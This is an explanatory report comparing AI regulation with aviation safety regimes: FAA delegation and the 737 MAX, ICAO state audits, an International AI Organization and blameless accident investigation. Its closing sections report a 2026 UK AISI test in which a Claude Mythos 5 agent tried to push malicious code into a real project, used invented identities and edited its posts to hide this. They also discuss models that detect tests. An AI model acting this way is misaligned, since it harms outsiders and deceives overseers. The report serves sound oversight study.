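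Congress had moved towards the stronger designs by the autumn. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But on 4 December the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wrote in *AI Threat Prevention Act* that federal law still did not require anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release.

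In August ARI wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the administration was already using the most forceful part of certification, the power to block a release, without the agreed list of requirements that certification starts with.

### The 737 MAX and delegated approval

Manufacturers know more about their aircraft than any regulator does, and the FAA has long let them do some of its checking. It authorises company employees to approve designs and tests on its behalf while the company still pays them. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The FAA eventually let them do even the safety assessment that covered MCAS, the software behind the airliner's two fatal crashes.

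Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The software could push the nose down by moving part of the tail, and it relied on a single sensor. Boeing's engineers assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so they classed such a failure in normal flight as "major". If they had classed it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design.

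Boeing made its MCAS software much more powerful in 2016, after flight tests. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know its full extent and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, the flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that told pilots how to respond. FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way in March 2019, killing 157 people.

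The MAX returned to American service after 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and cannot overpower the pilots. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, and penalises managers who interfere with those employees. To carry out another part of the law, the FAA issued guidance in 2024 telling manufacturers to document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots are expected to react. Congress changed how delegation worked but kept it, because the FAA could not do all the work itself.

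An AI regulator would face the same shortage of expertise, and the mistakes over MCAS could easily happen again. Developers already classify the dangers of their own models, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra "Critical". A developer that chose a lower rating could avoid the strictest safeguards, just as Boeing avoided the rule against single failures. Developers also change their products after testing. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would publish new test results for a model that was "materially more capable" than its predecessors or had materially weaker safeguards. The developer would be the first to decide what counts as material.

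AI regulators have the advantage of having few companies to check. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and argues that government staff could examine them directly sooner than anyone could build an industry of certified private assessors. ARI agrees that the government should do all the examinations at first. It would later let private assessors share the work, with two assessors for each area of risk, one of them chosen by the government. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random, to discourage companies from shopping for a lenient one. Either arrangement would be more independent than Boeing's, but the examiners would still need to understand the models as well as the people who built them do.

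### Can an examiner trust the result?

Aviation's methods rely on engineers knowing what each part is for. No one has that knowledge of a frontier model, and researchers cannot yet predict from its weights what it will do in a new situation. An examiner can observe a failure but usually cannot calculate how often it will recur. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, although OpenAI's plan depends on measuring both.

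Supporters of certification can fairly reply that regulators often approve products without a complete theory of how they work, as when drug regulators accept clinical trial results for a medicine that nobody fully understands. But a drug trial measures effects in patients like those who will take the drug, while an AI test cannot sample everything that millions of users will try. A more useful reply is that an examiner can refuse approval without a complete theory. Tests can justify blocking a model more firmly than calling one safe, because a model that plans a workable cyberattack under test has that ability, while a model that doesn't may only have been asked in the wrong way.

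Even that conclusion is weaker if a model can detect tests, the problem Rost raised, because its test runs are then no longer a sample of ordinary use. More runs do not help, because the model could behave well in all of them and differently after release.

Car regulators faced this problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to use tests that closely resemble real work and to keep monitoring models after release. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception deliberately, so investigators could find it in the software and hold people responsible. A model may learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it, and there may be no such code to find.

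### Queues and incumbents

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his argument that models would wait in long queues for approval while China ignored the same constraints. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain rules that it can easily meet but that new companies and open-weight developers cannot.

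Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller competitors, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework support his claim about small firms, but they do not help a company that is about to become large. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's plan, under which a start-up would have to pay for audits and evaluations just as it reached the frontier.

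Capture can also make rules too lenient, and Boeing's relationship with the FAA is the better example of this. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements of recursive self-improvement with the companies, using data they supply. Khan observes that whoever shapes the measurement also shapes what counts as dangerous, even if an independent agency applies the rule. The usual protections are to publish the methods, have outsiders check them, and leave the final wording to the government.

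As for innovation, Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Neither point fully answers the objection, because restaurants do not need a new permit every time they change the menu, and labelling does not delay a model's release. A closer equivalent is China's requirement, in place since 2023, that many public chatbots undergo a security assessment and be registered with the authorities, though officials are largely concerned with the content of the chatbots' answers.

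Sacks is right that the pace of aviation certification would not suit AI, because a five-year process would outlast several generations of models. But waiting times depend on the number of examiners and the number of products they must check, and a regime for about five American companies need not have the queues of a public licensing office. It would need enough examiners and a firm deadline, with a short extension if they missed it. Certification would still delay developers somewhat, and Amodei accepts that regulation can reduce a product's benefits. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm the checks prevent, which no one has measured for AI.

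### Weights that nobody can recall

An airworthiness directive works because regulators know where the aircraft are. Each aircraft has a registration number and an operator who must obey the order, and a grounded airliner is hard to hide. Recalling an AI model is even easier if it runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off for every customer within minutes. ARI's emergency orders and Anthropic's restrictions on models already in use would both work in this case.

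They would fail for open-weight models, because no register records who has a copy. An order to the developer would stop new downloads from its own site but not affect existing copies. The developer also cannot see how people use those copies. Khan notes that this leaves a gap in OpenAI's plan for reporting incidents, which gives the duty to developers who would not know an incident had happened. Thieves could create the same problem with a closed model by stealing its weights, which is why both companies want security requirements.

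For an open-weight model, the check before release is the only one that can prevent harm, so it has to be stricter. An examiner would learn little from testing the model with its safeguards in place, because users can remove them. The examiner would have to test what the model can do after someone has retrained it to cooperate with harmful requests. A regulator could also require the developer to offer the model through its own computers for some months before publishing the weights, so that serious problems appeared while the developer could still withdraw it. This period would be the closest equivalent to an aircraft's early years in service.

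The burden would fall on the developers and researchers who depend on open models, including many of the companies that Sacks says certification would shut out. Kahn reports that Amodei favours "rules of the road" that leave room for open weights while addressing their particular risks. Neither his essay nor Anthropic's framework explains what those rules would be.

A national regulator also has no power over models from abroad. An American agency could refuse to let an American company publish its weights, but if a Chinese developer released a comparable model, people in the United States could download it the same day. Aviation regulators can keep a foreign airliner out of their airspace, but a downloaded file doesn't pass through a checkpoint where a regulator could stop it. To prevent the release, someone would have to persuade the developer's own government to regulate the developer.

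## Auditing states instead of companies: the ICAO model

No aviation regulator has enough inspectors to check every foreign airline, pilot and aircraft that flies into its country. Under the Chicago Convention, each state supervises its own aviation industry, other states accept the certificates it issues, and ICAO audits whether the supervision is good enough. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, with much harsher penalties for states whose supervision falls short.

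### How a standard becomes binding

A new ICAO standard usually begins as a proposal from a state, an industry group or one of ICAO's expert panels. The Air Navigation Commission, a committee of technical specialists, reviews the draft, sends it to all member states for comment and revises it. The 36 states on the Council then vote, and adoption needs a two-thirds majority. The standard takes effect about three months later unless most member states register their disapproval. Governments usually get several more months to change their own rules before the standard applies. The process takes about two years on average.

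National parliaments don't have to ratify ICAO standards. The standards bind member states by default, which is why the FAA calls them "presumptively binding". A state that cannot or will not comply must notify ICAO of how its practice differs, and ICAO informs the other members. If the Council has amended an existing standard, the state has 60 days to give notice.

A state that files a difference may keep a laxer rule at home, but other states no longer have to accept the certificates and licences it issues under that rule. The convention obliges states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Trager and colleagues point out that China's aviation law repeats this condition and that the EU has a similar rule.

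### What the auditors look for

ICAO has audited national regulators since 1999 and has monitored them continuously since 2013. Its auditors assess the state's oversight of airlines, not the airlines themselves. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* lists eight "critical elements" of good oversight: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a working authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems. Auditors check for these elements in eight areas, including aircraft operations, airworthiness and accident investigation.

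ICAO's auditors work through a standard list of questions, such as whether the state trains its inspectors regularly, and the state has to supply evidence for its answers. If the evidence falls short, the auditors record a finding. The score is the percentage of applicable questions that the state answers satisfactorily, so a state that satisfies the auditors on 420 of 600 applicable questions scores 70%.

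The average score was 67.71% at the end of 2024 (ICAO, 2025) and 69% for 2025 (ICAO, *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities*). At the end of 2024, the weakest critical element was the resolution of known safety problems, at 57%, followed by surveillance and qualified staff, both at about 63%. An AI auditor who only read a country's statutes would miss weaknesses of this kind. But states can improve quickly. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026 (Logistafrica, *Nigeria*, 2026).

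If auditors doubt that a state can properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern", often called a red flag. At the end of 2024, nine were open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. ICAO also publishes each state's scores. Its *Safety Audit Results* warns that a concern does not necessarily indicate a particular fault in the companies the state supervises.

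The programme depends on states to cooperate, and they often delay. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports only 20 audits and other checks in 2025, with seven postponed. At that rate ICAO would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members once. Auditors recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. Serkan Simitcioglu, who runs the monitoring work, sees a need to explore time limits on old audit results, which can describe a regulator that has since changed completely.

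ICAO also audits airport and airline security, but it shares the concerns from those audits only on a secure website. At the end of 2024 the site listed 24 open concerns in 11 states. States had dealt with another 17 before ICAO posted them, which suggests that governments will sometimes fix a weakness to keep other governments from seeing it. An AI body could likewise publish scores for a country's laws and staffing while restricting access to its findings on how well companies protect their model weights.

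### The penalties come from other states

ICAO does not penalize states for bad audits, but governments that control access to large markets do. The FAA assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards and publishes its ratings. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists two grades, Category 1 for countries that comply and Category 2 for those that do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones or sell seats through an American partner.

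The FAA's ratings can differ from ICAO's findings. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list dated 18 April, puts Ecuador in Category 1, although ICAO had reported an unresolved concern there less than four months earlier. It puts Bangladesh in Category 2, although ICAO reported no such concern about it. A second assessor can catch problems the first missed, but countries may then receive conflicting results.

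The EU is stricter and bans airlines outright, 154 in total according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). It banned 126 because regulators in 16 countries supervise them poorly, and only six for their own safety failings. The other 22 are Russian. A well-run airline can therefore lose access to Europe because its government is incompetent, which gives it a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

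This pressure can be slow to work. In June 2026 the EU lifted a 20-year ban on all Kyrgyz airlines. Kyrgyzstan's regulator had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). Passengers may add to the pressure. In a survey reported in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8% of Europeans said they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline, though just 12% check the list before flying.

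### Thailand, from failed audit to recovery

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how the government certified airlines. By late March it had told other governments of a significant safety concern but had not yet announced it publicly. Japan blocked new flights from Thailand, and the budget airlines Thai AirAsia X, NokScoot and Asia Atlantic had to cancel services, according to The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety* (2015). AIN's *Thai Carriers Subject to Checks after ICAO Safety Audit* (2015) reports that China and South Korea also banned new flights, while Singapore inspected Thai aircraft more often.

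Existing flights continued. In a statement quoted in ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand* (2015), Thai Airways said it had come to rely on foreign regulators for oversight and that their more frequent audits had allowed it to keep flying to their countries. In December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2. SCB EIC (2015), the research unit of a Thai bank, nevertheless called the damage "mild and limited", because the airlines had lost only the chance to add flights to Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and the United States. The EU also audited Thailand but did not ban its airlines.

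The Thai government replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). In 2016 CAAT hired the advisory arm of the British regulator to help it recertify every Thai airline that flew abroad. By October 2017 it had recertified 11 airlines and ICAO had lifted the red flag. CAAT (2017) thanked experts from Britain, France, Japan and the EU for their help.

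The FAA took much longer. Its reassessment began in November 2024 and produced 36 findings for Thailand to correct, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). The FAA restored Category 1 in April 2025. CAAT (2025) presented United Airlines' return to Bangkok that October as a sign of renewed confidence, but the new rating probably had less to do with it than that suggests. United had been away for more than 11 years, so it left before the failed audit, and Category 2 does not stop American airlines from operating their own flights to a country.

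Thailand needed technical help as well as pressure to recover, and so did Mexico. The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023, after sending experts there several times. American airlines had an interest in Mexico's recovery because the downgrade had stopped them from selling tickets under their own names on flights operated by Mexican airlines, as FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) explains.

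### An International AI Organization

Trager and 11 co-authors, including two Microsoft employees, want states to set up an International AI Organization. It would practise jurisdictional certification, which means certifying that a state regulates its AI companies adequately rather than certifying the companies or their models. It would not cover military and intelligence systems, on which the authors expect slower progress.

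A state would have to adopt the organisation's minimum standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them. The proposal outlines three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train or release a model above a compute threshold. The suggested threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's figure. Developers would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and record of compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third kind of licence and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. Without that rental ban, a developer in a lax state could train its model on chips in a strict one.

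Small states could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, though they would still have to impose any penalties themselves. This would spare them the cost of building an expert agency, which Thailand found difficult even in aviation, a much older industry.

Certification would matter because member states would let in AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain was certified. They could also refuse to export advanced chips or AI models to uncertified states. Altman's forum of July 2026 would use a similar incentive.

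ICAO has no equivalent of this certificate. It gives each state a score and leaves other governments to decide how to respond, whereas the AI organisation's verdict would carry trade penalties. The organisation would therefore face far more political pressure than ICAO's auditors do. Judging by ICAO's average score of 69%, hardly any state would qualify if the organisation demanded perfect compliance. If it accepted less, it would have to decide which failings a state could have and still sell AI abroad.

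### Making enforcement a condition of membership

Suppose ten countries agree to bar AI products from a state that lets its companies ignore the rules. They then face what economists call a collective-action problem. All ten benefit if the ban is enforced, but each would rather let its own businesses keep buying and leave enforcement to the other nine. If they all do this, the ban collapses.

Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. A country that kept buying from the outsider would then lose its certificate, and the other nine would have to bar its products too. A country is better off enforcing the ban when *pL* is greater than *g*, where *g* is what it gains by ignoring the ban, *L* is what it would lose if the others shut it out, and *p* is the chance that they do. A country that earns $1 billion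 a year from the forbidden trade and $20 billion from trade with the other members should comply if it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 5%.

The penalties would already be in national law, so governments would not have to find the political will to punish each new offender. The ban would be enforced unless they acted together to stop it.

The scheme still requires someone to withdraw the offender's certificate. This would be easy if the offender were a small state. But if other states depended on its AI, their own ban would hurt them badly, so they would look for a reason to let it keep the certificate, and *p* would fall. The authors admit that a key state's departure could set off a cascade in which the agreement lost its compulsory enforcement or collapsed. They also expect the stronger version to need more political will at the start.

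### What the plan takes from shipping and banking

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits states much as ICAO does and also has no power to punish them. Governments enforce the rules at their ports, where they can detain or turn away a ship whose home state is out of compliance. A ship that has called at a non-compliant port may also face costly inspections at the next one. This is the nearest existing model for checking a whole supply chain, because a ship can face consequences for the ports it has visited as well as for its home state.

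Shipping also offers a precedent for compulsory enforcement. Under the main treaty on pollution from ships, member states must apply the treaty's rules to visiting ships, including ships registered in states that never joined. Owners can register their ships in a lax country, but this helps them less if they still need to use strict ports. AI developers might also move to lax countries, and strict countries could limit the benefit of moving by making access to their markets conditional on following their rules.

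The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering. It is not based on a treaty. Microsoft argues that states accepted formal treaties more readily in the 1940s than they do now, and if that is right, FATF is a useful precedent. Its assessors examine both a country's laws and 11 practical outcomes, and the AI plan would probably copy this. FATF puts countries with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists, which can make banks wary of dealing with them.

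The evidence that these regimes work is weaker than the proposal suggests. Trager and colleagues note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew enormously. But aircraft, navigation and training also improved greatly in those years, and ICAO's universal audits only began in 1999. Trager and colleagues also report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

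They cite Hoffman and colleagues to support tying the rules to trade. That study found that treaties about trade and finance tended to achieve their aims, but a safety agreement with a trade penalty is not a trade treaty. The study's finding on enforcement supports their proposal better, as does the Montreal Protocol, whose members agreed not to trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with states outside the treaty.

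### How the design protects company secrets

An international inspector inside OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory could learn secrets that rival companies and governments would value highly. Under the certification plan, a company would deal with its own government's regulator, which Trager and colleagues call a "firewall", and the international organisation would examine that regulator. The idea is sound, and countries with leading companies should find it easier to join such an organisation than one with its own inspectors.

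Secrets could still leak when the organisation wrote its standards. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, for example, the organisation might need to lower its threshold, and the reason for the change would reveal the discovery. The authors suggest that only a few trusted staff should see sensitive information. A government could also recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, though the authors accept that other states would find this less persuasive. As a last resort, the government could assess other countries separately, as the FAA does.

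Auditing states instead of companies also hides problems inside companies from the auditors. An audit of the FAA's laws, staffing and procedures would probably not have uncovered the mistaken assumption about MCAS in Boeing's safety analysis. An international body that audited states on AI safety would depend just as much on what the national regulator had noticed and was willing to report. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI company could run an impressive agency and still go easy on that company.

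### A model does not have to land

Unlike an airliner, which needs a runway, an AI model can reach users online or as a download. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls will have to evolve. They also point to techniques for marking digital files and tracing their origins.

Their reply holds for companies that want to sell AI openly. A government can forbid banks, hospitals and its own departments to use an uncertified service, and can order app stores to remove it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. Some people will get around such a ban, but a business that needs customers, contracts and insurance usually cannot.

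It does not hold for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away has little revenue for an import ban to threaten. Dishonest users can also remove the developer's mark from a downloaded model, or retrain the model and sell it under another name. The supply-chain rule is even harder to apply. It would require any AI involved in developing a product to come from a certified state, and since programmers everywhere now use AI to write code, this could cover almost anything that contains software. Customs officers could not check compliance, so governments would have to rely on companies' declarations and punish the false ones they discovered.

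A deeper difference from aviation is how directly a ban protects people. When the EU bans an unsafe airline, it immediately protects people on the ground in Europe. An import ban on AI would not stop a criminal in an uncertified state from using a model to attack a European hospital, since the criminal is not selling anything to Europe. The ban would reduce that danger only if it persuaded the uncertified state to regulate its developers.

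Chip controls are more like aviation, because chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones. These controls could prevent a state from training new frontier models, or at least make training slower and more expensive. They would do much less to limit the use of existing models, which need far less compute to run than to train.

### States that can afford to stay out

Thailand gave in to pressure because its airlines needed foreign airports, but Russia has held out for longer. After its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia moved hundreds of leased foreign aircraft onto its own register, and ICAO raised a significant safety concern that remained open at the end of 2024. The FAA puts Russia in Category 2 and the EU bans 22 of its airlines, but those airlines still fly within Russia and to countries that accept them.

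The United States and China could hold out more easily because both have large home markets and other countries want their models. A group that excluded American AI would give up many of the best models, so its threat to do so would not be very believable. China might also see little to gain from the chip rules. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 for strategic reasons, and Trager and colleagues say certification would probably be necessary for such exports but not sufficient. China could therefore join, regulate its companies well and still not get the chips.

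The paper proposes giving the leading AI states more say on the governing board, or starting with a smaller group and expanding it. It argues that the great powers share an interest in preventing catastrophes, but acknowledges that their interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. A smaller group could put pressure on states that need access to its market. The EU's market, for example, is large enough that foreign technology companies have often changed their products to suit its rules. But the group could not force the United States to regulate its own developers, and without the United States it would also lose much of its control over chips.

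### Would trade law allow the ban?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not discriminate between each other's products. Trager and colleagues reply that trade law makes exceptions for measures needed to protect life and health, and for essential security interests. A WTO panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to it, how severely the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.

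A well-designed ban on unsafe AI services could probably survive a legal challenge, as the paper argues, because few judges would dismiss the aim of preventing mass casualties. But a government would have trouble showing that a ban made people safer if anyone could download the same model for free. The wider supply-chain rule is more vulnerable, because it would shut out a safe car if an engineer had used uncertified AI to design it. The paper says only that the exceptions "can arguably" cover how a product was made.

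They also expect the organisation's standards to help, because WTO rules favour product regulations based on international standards. But for this purpose the WTO counts a body as international only if it is open to all WTO members. A closed club of allies would lose this advantage, so a group that started small would need to let any qualifying state join. Even a government that lost its case might face little pressure to back down. The WTO's appeals court stopped hearing cases in December 2019 for lack of judges, and losing governments have since often been able to block rulings by appealing to it.

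### Rules that take years

Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014. In November 2015, ICAO adopted a standard requiring airlines to track their aircraft every 15 minutes over the oceans, but the standard applied only from November 2018. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time. ICAO can move faster when the rule is simple. In February 2016 its Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect on 1 April.

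Trager and colleagues think an AI organisation could be quicker, especially if it were a private body or a public-private partnership like those that write industrial and accounting standards. But the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to produce a standard, and its accounting counterpart spent two decades on its rules for insurance contracts. Trager and colleagues also hoped that governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, noting that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in little more than a month, but three years later no such organisation exists.

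They argue more convincingly that national regulators could do the urgent work. The international standard could require every state to have an agency with the power to stop a dangerous release and the staff to test new models, without prescribing the tests. The agency could then change its tests in a week if a new model made them obsolete. Tests would be less uniform across states, and the auditors would have to judge whether different tests were equally strict.

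The audits need not be as slow as ICAO's. ICAO has to cover 193 states, nearly all of which have airlines or airports, while only a few states have companies that build frontier models. A modest team could visit each of those few states every year if their governments agreed not to postpone the audits.

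## Investigating accidents and near misses without blame

Regulators certify aircraft and audit states to catch dangers before they hurt anyone. People in aviation also learn from the accidents that still happen, and in Downer's account this learning does more for safety than the tests a new design has to pass. Independent investigators work out why an aircraft crashed and publish their findings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics also report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, in return for some protection from punishment. Neither arrangement gives anyone the power to approve or ground aircraft.

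### Who investigates a crash

ICAO adopted its standards for accident investigation, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, in 1951. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Prosecutors and victims' families can still pursue whoever was responsible, but in separate proceedings, because a mechanic who expects to hear their statement read out in court will say as little as possible to investigators.

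The state where an accident happens leads the investigation, through an authority independent of its aviation regulator, or delegates the investigation to another state. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state of its operator, can each send an accredited representative, who may examine the wreckage, see the evidence and bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. When a Boeing crashes abroad, the American representative comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and Boeing's engineers work under that representative. The NTSB leads or supports over 200 foreign investigations in this role, in addition to more than 1,000 at home.

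The lead state must send the other states and ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days. It later sends them a draft of the final report and normally allows 60 days for comments. If it rejects an objection, it attaches the objection to the report on request. It should publish the final report within a year of the accident or, if it doesn't, issue a progress statement on each anniversary. A state that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to explain what action it will take or why it will take none.

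In 2023 IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that states had met the convention's requirements in only 96 of the 214 accident investigations from the previous five years. The rule about who leads an investigation can also leave a state investigating its own actions. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, and Iran led the investigation because the aircraft had crashed on its territory. Canada and Ukraine, which had both lost citizens, rejected its report as inadequate.

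Accident investigators can recommend changes but cannot require them. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. A year later it was still pressing Congress, complaining that a House bill would leave out many of the recommendations, including one to make collision-warning equipment compulsory.

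### What a pilot gets for confessing

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing 92 people, because its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the programme in 1976 as a neutral third party. NASA still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

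Anyone involved in flying can file a report. NASA's analysts read it, call the reporter if they need more detail, remove names and other identifying facts, and add the account to a public database. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards without naming the reporter. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

The immunity is limited. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no other violation on record from the past five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on reports of them with the names attached. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year.

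### Have these arrangements prevented accidents?

Accident investigations have probably made flying safer, but as with ICAO's audits, no one has isolated their effect from other improvements. The clearest evidence concerns particular hazards. Between 1964 and 1985, wind shear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction, contributed to 26 major airliner accidents in the United States, which killed 620 people. Investigators repeatedly identified wind shear as a cause, and after a crash at Dallas in 1985 the FAA required airliners to carry warning equipment. Such accidents have been very rare since the mid-1990s. The equipment and better weather radar account for much of the decline, but regulators would not have known to require the equipment if investigators had attributed the crashes only to pilot error.

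Denmark provides good evidence that people report more when they are protected from punishment. After a 2001 law gave its air traffic controllers this protection for most mistakes, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase reflects greater willingness to report and does not measure safety. ASRS totals are limited in a similar way. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns against using them to estimate how often something happens.

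Reports also don't prevent accidents unless someone acts on them. After the Washington collision, the NTSB found 85 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically, and the FAA had the data before the collision.

### A British test reaches the real internet

AI also had a near miss in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a hacking exercise for AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own. The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

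AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun three days before. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

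AISI openly described how it had contributed, much as an air accident report lists contributing factors. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as if it had no legitimate solution. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

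On 23 October AISI published a second report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether Mythos 5 had attacked a real person only because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise. During a long task, a model regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

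After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, six of the eight models tested sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

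Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. It reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

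According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested, but not on why newer ones did better. The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise tests more often, which AISI could not rule out. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of being in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's later models did so much more often.

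### How the inquiry compares with Annex 13

| | Air accident under Annex 13 | The July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Who led | An independent authority | AISI, which had designed and run the test |
| Who had the records | The investigators, with help from the manufacturer's state | AISI had the transcripts, Anthropic the training records |
| Who had to publish | The lead state | Nobody, though AISI and Anthropic both did |
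| What others must do | Answer formal recommendations | Nothing |

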